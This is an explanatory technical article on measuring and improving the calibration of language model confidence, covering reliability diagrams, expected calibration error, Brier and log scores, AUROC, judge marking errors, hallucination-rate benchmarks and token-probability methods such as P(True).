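# Calibration of language model confidence on clean inputs: methods and their limits

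## Confidence, correctness and calibration in language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, and people ask them many questions whose answers they cannot easily check. Some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. It would help to give each answer a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right.

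Suppose a weather forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days. If it rains on about eighty of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rains on only sixty, the forecaster is overconfident, and if it rains on ninety-five, underconfident. A single dry day is not enough to show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the calibration of eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025. They used six sets of questions and prompted the models to give a probability that each answer was correct. The average stated confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct.

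### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for that token as the next piece of the text. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

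p(token k) = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the text "So long and thanks for" using a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then either always chooses the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end of the reply. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

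Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model also assigns probabilities to pieces of text, not to claims. Jurafsky and Martin note that the reply about Darwin might instead be a full sentence beginning with "The". A middling probability for "Charles" may therefore reflect uncertainty only about the phrasing, not about who the author is.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question or follow a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers show it instructions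 paired with good responses, push it toward responses that people or other models preferred, and reward it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Each step shifts the token probabilities, usually to improve responses rather than to make the probabilities match accuracy. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that base models are often well calibrated and that post-training tends to worsen their calibration.

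### Marking an answer right or wrong

Researchers must decide which answers are correct before they can compare confidence with correctness. For short factual questions, they write a reference answer in advance and compare the model's answer with it. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so they often use a second language model, called the judge, to make the comparison. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

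*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions whose answers are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under the judge's instructions, a number must match the reference to the reference's last significant figure, so if the reference is 120k, "115k" is correct and "113k" is incorrect. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect and "I don't know" is not attempted. In the revised benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), an answer that hedges but commits to a wrong candidate is still incorrect, while one that offers several candidates and settles on none is not attempted. The judge's prompt in *Cortex* (2026) still uses the same three grades, set out in a few lines.

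A reply marked "not attempted" contains no claim to be confident in, so calibration in the strict sense covers only the questions the model answered. The marks can also be wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines errors that judging models make because of their own knowledge. When a judge marks a right answer wrong, the answering model's confidence looks too high even if it was sound.

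### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which depends only on the question and measures how widely the model's possible answers spread, from confidence, which also depends on one particular answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the field treats one as simply the lack of the other, and for simplicity it does the same.

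Lin and colleagues (2023) use the question of which city Zeus was the patron god of. If a model gave "Olympia" a probability of 0.7, "Corinth" 0.2 and "Athens" 0.1 (invented numbers), its uncertainty could be measured by entropy, the sum of −p log p over the answers, which is about 0.80 with natural logarithms. The entropy is the same whichever answer the model gives, but the confidence is 0.7 if sampling produces "Olympia" and 0.2 if it produces "Corinth". Someone judging the answer "Corinth" therefore needs the 0.2. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found confidence the more reliable guide to whether a given response was correct.

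Entropy can also exceed 1 and is not the probability of anything, so researchers cannot check its calibration directly. A model that spreads its probability over several answers does not always lack knowledge. Lin and colleagues point out that, as of 2023, either 2017 or 2018 could be the answer to when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, because the team won the 2017 season's game in February 2018. A model that split its probability evenly between the two years would look uncertain even though both answers are correct.

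### Calibration belongs to a population of questions

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for neural networks that sort inputs into classes. For answers to questions, the definition reads:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

A model is calibrated if, among all the questions on which its confidence was c, the share it answered correctly is c. This share is a probability over a population of questions and their correct answers, so calibration does not apply to a single answer, which is simply right or wrong. This match between confidence and accuracy must hold at each level of confidence separately, because otherwise overconfidence at one level could cancel underconfidence at another and leave average confidence equal to overall accuracy.

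Whether a model is calibrated depends on the population of questions it is asked. For example, a model might assign 0.8 confidence to every answer and be right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of chemistry questions. On an even mixture of the two, it is right 80% of the time and so is perfectly calibrated. If users ask it nine chemistry questions for every geography question, it is right 68% of the time and so is overconfident by 12 percentage points, even though the model has not changed.

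Michael and colleagues found something similar. Their models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On science trivia and on reading passages from the SAT, a college admission test, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The overall figures of 88% and 79% therefore apply to one particular mix of questions, and a mix with more logic puzzles would probably have shown a wider gap.

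The researchers also built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official US life tables. On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real figure was 9.6%. With wider margins they tended toward underconfidence. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard–easy effect. A likely explanation is that confidence changes much less with difficulty than accuracy does.

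### Accuracy, hedging and "contextual calibration"

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. The highest possible accuracy on LifeEval is 56.8%. Claude Haiku 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 53.0%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from 2025, scored 54.2%. Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8%, while o3's averaged 54.1%, almost equal to its accuracy. Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. Among the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues compared in 2017, a deep modern network made fewer errors than a small older one but was much more overconfident.

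A calibrated model still makes mistakes. As Hu and colleagues stress, it is wrong three times in ten when its confidence is 70%. It also need not be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the answers that turn out right.

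Hedged wording is also distinct from numerical confidence. Jurafsky and Martin list the habit of writing "definitely" before wrong answers separately from poor calibration, which concerns the score or probability attached to an answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses one prompt that asks for an answer with a confidence score between 0 and 100, and another that asks the model to convey any uncertainty by hedging. The score can be used directly in the equation above, but a word like "probably" must first be assigned a number.

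"Contextual calibration" is a misleading name for the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to make OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 better at tasks such as labelling a film review "Positive" or "Negative" after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The models favoured certain labels whatever the review said. To measure this bias, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", which should score 50% for each label. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave it 61.8% Positive. The method divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A", then picks the label with the larger result. A review that scored 0.60 Positive and 0.40 Negative would get 0.97 and 1.05 after the correction, so the answer would change to Negative.

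Zhao and colleagues' procedure raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it does not use information about whether answers were correct, so nothing in it ties confidence to accuracy. They compare it to zeroing a set of scales and state in a footnote that their goal is distinct from calibration in the statistical sense. Hu and colleagues use the word more broadly, and also call a model miscalibrated if it picks 7 far too often when asked for a random number. Only what they call semantic miscalibration, confidence that does not reflect correctness, falls under the definition given here.

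### Where confidence comes from and what it is for

There are four main ways to get a confidence score for a language model's answer. The first is to use the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens as it generated them. The second is to ask the model to write its confidence as a number or a phrase, which is called stated confidence. The third is to ask the same question several times and take the share of answers that agree. The fourth is to train an estimator on answers already marked right or wrong. One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

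These methods can disagree about the same answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025 and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Each reply was just a date with no sign of doubt, so the guessing became apparent only when the question was repeated.

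Researchers have developed and tested nearly all of these methods on clean inputs. These are well-formed questions that have one accepted answer, have no misleading material around them, and come from the same kind of source as the labelled examples used to fit a correction or choose a threshold.

Confidence is useful for deciding when not to rely on an answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a network with low confidence should hand the case to a doctor, and Shorinwa and colleagues mention robots that ask a person for guidance. Where no person is available, a system can abstain. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. Answering at confidence c then scores c − 4(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only when c is above 0.8, so the system should answer only above that threshold. This rule works only if the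 confidence is calibrated. For a system that answered every question, the average confidence that Michael and colleagues measured would predict a gain of 0.40 points per question, but the average accuracy they measured would produce a loss of 0.05.

Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They argue that this trains models to answer confidently when they are uncertain.

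A system can also use confidence to choose which model answers a question. A cheap model answers when its confidence is high, and the remaining questions go to a stronger, more expensive one. If the cheap model is overconfident, questions it gets wrong don't reach the stronger model, which might have answered them correctly. Hu and colleagues argue that in systems that send each query to a specialist model, the router needs to be calibrated too.

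Developers who want to set such a threshold get little help from the companies that make the models. Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report was the last to include them.

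## How calibration is measured

No test is large enough to check calibration separately at every level of confidence. For example, only one answer may have a confidence of exactly 0.83. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the fraction of its answers that are correct.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram presents this comparison as a graph. Researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and sort the answers into them by confidence. Each bin becomes a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its answers that are correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.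 A good diagram also gives the number of answers in each bin, because a bin with only six answers can be far from the diagonal by chance.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in the bin and N the number in the whole test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses three levels of confidence:

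| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.14

This model is overconfident in all three bins, so its ECE equals the difference between its average confidence, 0.85, and its overall accuracy, 0.71. The ECE is never smaller than that difference, and it is larger when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Michael and colleagues measured an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%, so the ECE for those answers taken together is at least 0.09.

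### The Brier score and the log score

Other measures need no bins because they score each answer separately and average the results. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.95² = 0.9025. The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.2135.

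In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The calibration term is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is large when most high-confidence answers are right and most low-confidence answers are wrong. The last term depends only on the overall accuracy. For the model in the table, the sum is 0.0205 − 0.0129 + 0.2059 = 0.2135.

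The model's miscalibration therefore raises its score by more than its resolution lowers it. The model would have scored better, at 0.2059, if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.71, its overall accuracy. Replacing its three confidence levels with the observed accuracies, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, would reduce the calibration term to zero and the score to 0.1930.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln(c) for a right answer with confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a model that misstated the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then claimed to be "100%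 confident". That answer alone would make the model's average log score infinite. Researchers often avoid this by capping confidence slightly below 1, but the choice of cap then affects the result.

The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes two lines of algebra. Let p be the true probability that an answer is right and q the confidence reported. The expected score is

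p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, meaning that a model can get a better average score by reporting a confidence other than the true probability. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. This rule rewards a model for claiming certainty whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Proper rules remove this incentive, so developers also use them as rewards in training.

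### Measures of discrimination

Two common measures depend only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

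If a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only those at 0.9 and 0.6 are right, there are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The prediction rejection ratio measures how much a system gains by withholding its least confident answers. Researchers remove answers one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, and note the accuracy of those that remain. In the example, accuracy goes from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2 and then to 1, an average of 0.667. A perfect ordering would remove both wrong answers first and average 0.792. Removing answers at random would leave accuracy at 0.5 on average. The ratio is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

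(0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

The prediction rejection ratio is 1 when confidence ranks the answers perfectly by quality, about 0 when the ranking is random and negative when it is worse than random. Unlike AUROC, it also works when answers have degrees of quality, as translations do. Some versions stop after removing the least confident half of the answers, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

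Discrimination, like calibration, depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the earlier model, which is right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of chemistry questions, states those figures as its confidence instead of always stating 0.8. Its AUROC within either subject is 0.5, because all its answers in that subject have the same confidence. On an even mixture of the two subjects, its AUROC is 0.73, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish correct chemistry answers from incorrect ones.

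### The constant predictor

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are equal, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of answers is tied.

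A more informative model could have the same accuracy. If it gave half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and was right on 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, its ECE would also be 0, but its Brier score would be 0.17 and its AUROC 0.74. A user with time to check only half the answers could check those with a confidence of 0.5.

A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence helps in judging any single answer. A developer could easily get an ECE near 0 by measuring the model's accuracy on some labelled questions and attaching that number to every later answer to similar questions. A high AUROC also has a limit. It does not show that confidence values are usable as probabilities, because dividing them all by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged.

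*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty and how each was evaluated. Methods that compare repeated answers, including semantic entropy, are usually tested on ranking (also called discrimination), as are simple scores computed from token probabilities. Older approaches that train several networks or treat the network's weights as uncertain are usually tested on calibration. Many methods that do well in published comparisons have therefore shown that they can sort answers, but not that an output of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. In their own experiments, Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods with seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers includes a correct one.

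### Problems with ECE and proposed repairs

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds 50 answers at 0.62, of which 36 are right, and 50 at 0.68, of which 29 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the gap is zero. If the researcher splits the bin at 0.65, each half has a gap of 0.10, because the model was underconfident at 0.62 and overconfident at 0.68, and these errors cancel in the wider bin.

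Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each holds fewer answers, which biases ECE upward in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers in a bin, all with a confidence of 0.5, it will often get four, six or seven right instead of five, and the gap between accuracy and confidence will average 0.12. With 1,000 answers, the gap would average 0.013. Because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, these chance differences don't cancel across bins. A small test can therefore make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, and two models tested on different numbers of questions are hard to compare.

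One partial fix is to put the same number of answers in each bin, so that none is nearly empty. Another is to estimate the bias and subtract it. A simple check is to simulate the test many times. Each simulation keeps the model's confidence values, randomly marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and calculates the ECE. The results show the range of scores that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of that size. If the real ECE falls within that range, the test offers little evidence of miscalibration.

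Models that write out their confidence often use only a few round numbers, which makes calibration harder to measure. If nearly every answer has a confidence of 0.95, the ECE is roughly the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the other points on the reliability diagram are based on only a few answers. Bins of equal size cannot separate answers with identical confidence. If many answers have a confidence of exactly 0.9, the result can also depend on whether the software puts 0.9 in the lower or upper bin. Giving each distinct value its own bin, as in the table of 100 answers, solves this as long as each value occurs often enough.

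Tiny changes in confidence can also produce large changes in ECE. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and assigns each a confidence of 0.50, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence then rises to 0.51 on the right answers and falls to 0.49 on the wrong ones, and a bin boundary lies at 0.50, the ECE jumps to 0.49.

Smooth ECE, which Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2023, avoids such jumps because it uses no bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it takes a weighted average of the differences between outcome and confidence, with weights that decline gradually with distance from that point. Errors in opposite directions at almost the same confidence then mostly cancel. The method sets the averaging width from the data by finding the width that equals the resulting error. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, it gives about 0.06 instead of 0.49. Smooth ECE is therefore a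 better measure of calibration, but it still measures only calibration, so the constant predictor would again score about 0.

Hu and colleagues object instead to what ECE leaves out. They call such measures valuable but "increasingly insufficient", because the measures come from classification, where a system picks one label from a fixed list, while language models now write long texts and act as agents. A long text can be broken into separate factual claims, each with its own confidence and graded separately. An agent's decision to look something up or ask for help is harder to fit into a reliability diagram, since it may have no single correct answer and it changes what happens next. None of the measures described so far shows whether confidence stays the same when someone rewords a question, so researchers measure that stability separately.

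### How marking errors affect the score

All these calculations assume that the marks are correct, so a judge's errors change the measured accuracy and every score based on it. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and the judge mismarks one in ten of the correct answers and one in ten of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 90 are correct. The judge accepts 81 of those and one of the ten wrong answers, so measured accuracy is 0.82 and the model seems overconfident by 0.08. At a confidence of 0.5, the errors cancel and the model still looks calibrated. Random marking errors therefore pull measured accuracy toward one half, and they distort it most at high confidence, where modern models place many of their answers.

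Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge rejects and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. To estimate a and b, people must mark a sample of the answers. The correction fails if the rates vary with confidence. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the answering model may accept the wrong answers to which the model gave the highest confidence, which would hide overconfidence. Marking errors can also inflate AUROC. If the judge tends to reject long answers and the confidence method gives long answers low values, the method will appear to predict errors better than it does, because it is partly predicting the judge's bias against long answers.

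Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compared several candidate judges with human marking and chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best. Their test of factual knowledge has a category for partly correct answers. For example, one question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and the judge marks "25" as partially correct. Measuring calibration requires each answer to be right or wrong, so someone has to decide how to count these partly correct answers. That decision can determine whether a model with many near misses looks calibrated or overconfident.

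The questions may also be faulty. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm behind AA-Omniscience, revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors when it updated the test in October. A wrong reference answer has the same effect as a judge's mistake, and the effect is most visible in models that answer correctly.

### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the source of widely quoted figures on how often leading models "hallucinate", which are easy to mistake for measures of calibration. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and Artificial Analysis now uses 3,000. The models have no search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The hallucination rate covers the questions that the model did not get right:

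hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The formula doesn't use confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model can have the worst possible rate. If a model answered all 100 questions on a test with a confidence of 0.7 and got 70 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0 and its hallucination rate would be 30/30, or 100%. Another model might abstain on 90 questions and answer ten with a confidence of 0.99, getting five right. Its hallucination rate would be 5/95, about 5%, but the ECE of its answers would be 0.49.

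The latest figures differ greatly between companies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as of late October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds two OpenAI models from November. Brackets give the reasoning effort the firm selected.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |
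| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis measured 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

A model with a hallucination rate of 50% can be wrong in far fewer than half of its answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 58% right, the figure is about one in fourteen.

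A model that knows more does not necessarily have a lower hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The difference between the two scores means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those errors make up more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates being compared are also based on different sets of questions.

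The net score can also reward a model that, like the constant predictor, treats every question the same. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Because a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, a model maximizes its expected net score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A calibrated model with a confidence of 0.6 on every question would therefore answer them all, and would get a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

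The instruction to answer only when confident does not specify a threshold such as 50% or 90%. Two models whose confidence tracks their accuracy equally well could therefore get very different rates because one answers at lower confidence than the other. Reasoning effort can also have a large effect on a single model's rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

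## Token probabilities as confidence

A developer who can read a model's token probabilities gets a confidence score with almost no extra computation, but some companies don't reveal these probabilities to users. The simplest case is an answer of a single token.

### Multiple-choice answers

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The network runs once, and the software reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability goes to other tokens, such as "The", so it helps to divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If A, B, C and D get 0.36, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, the total is 0.60 and the confidence in A is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

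Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that dividing an answer's probability by the total probability of the permitted answers improved discrimination much more in some models than in others. Among small models, it raised Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC across seven tasks from 0.54 to 0.75 but left GLM-4 9B's at 0.79.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters can be calibrated. They tested four Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

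Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can do well on an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the listed options, without judging whether any of them is right on its own.

### Written answers

For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities, each computed after the tokens before it:

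P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Darwin" 0.99, the probability of "Charles Darwin" is 0.79. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every step. Researchers therefore often use length normalization, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

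normalized score = exp((ln p(token 1) + … + ln p(token T)) / T)

This gives 0.9 for both answers. But the result is no longer the probability of anything, and it can be high even when the most important word has a low probability. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the token that names the person has a probability of 0.3. The product is 0.27, but the normalized score is 0.88 because the nine high-probability tokens outweigh the name.

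The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and computed its normalized score after different prompts, using five open-weight models and four sets of questions. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the models looked underconfident in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The ranking of answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 with the bare question to 0.76 with the original prompt. A calibration figure for written answers therefore applies to a model and prompt together.

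### One answer in several wordings

Even the exact product measures the probability of a text, and the same answer can take many forms. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that might name the capital of France in any of three ways. With invented probabilities, its possible replies could look like this:

| Reply | Probability |
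|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.20 |
| Lyon | 0.07 |
| It's Lyon | 0.03 |

The model's confidence in Paris should be 0.90, the sum of the first three rows, but the probability of the reply "Paris" is only 0.45. When an answer's probability is split across several wordings, the most probable reply can be wrong. For example, a right answer with three wordings at 0.2 each has a total probability of 0.6, but each wording is less probable than a wrong answer with a single wording at 0.4.

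The correct calculation adds up every text with the same meaning:

P(meaning) = sum of P(text) over all texts with that meaning

There are too many possible texts to list, so researchers estimate the total probability of an answer's meaning by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, which is also the first step in computing semantic entropy. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) stresses that a model supplies only a distribution over language, and that researchers have to define the meanings separately. If a question asks when an event happened, for example, confidence in "1934" depends on whether "the mid-1930s" belongs to the same group.

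### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by turning every question into a multiple-choice one. They sampled an answer from the model, then put the question and the answer into a new prompt that asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True), as the confidence. It comes from a single token, so long or unusual phrasing in the answer doesn't automatically lower it.

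P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5 without worked examples, but became reasonably well calibrated with twenty in the prompt. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. The researchers suggested that models have trouble judging their own mistakes because these lie close to the border of what they treat as true. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

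Xie and colleagues use a shorter version that asks whether the answer is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No". Confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of both words, so 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" gives 0.75. They tested this method on five open post-trained models without worked examples. On TriviaQA, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, so the scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, but ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, which is far too high to use the scores as probabilities.

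### Why training on text can produce calibration

During base model training, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each token its true frequency. Suppose the next word after a certain kind of passage is "north" 70% of the time and "south" 30%. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76.

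This argument applies to the best possible model, which training may not reach. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were also trained on log loss, yet they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between such classifiers and language models to how developers train them. Classifier developers care about the number of errors and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise, while language model developers watch the loss on new text closely and stop before it rises.

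Calibration in next-word prediction is measured against what people write, which may be false. If seven in ten texts repeat a misconception, a perfectly calibrated predictor gives it a probability of 0.7. A model that is calibrated on single tokens, averaged over all kinds of text, also may not be calibrated on the meaning of whole answers to a particular set of questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple developed a theory of when calibration over meanings should appear. For many questions, a base model might put a total probability of 0.7 on the different wordings of its most probable answer, but be right on only 60% of them. It could then reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer whenever the total is 0.7. If this change is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

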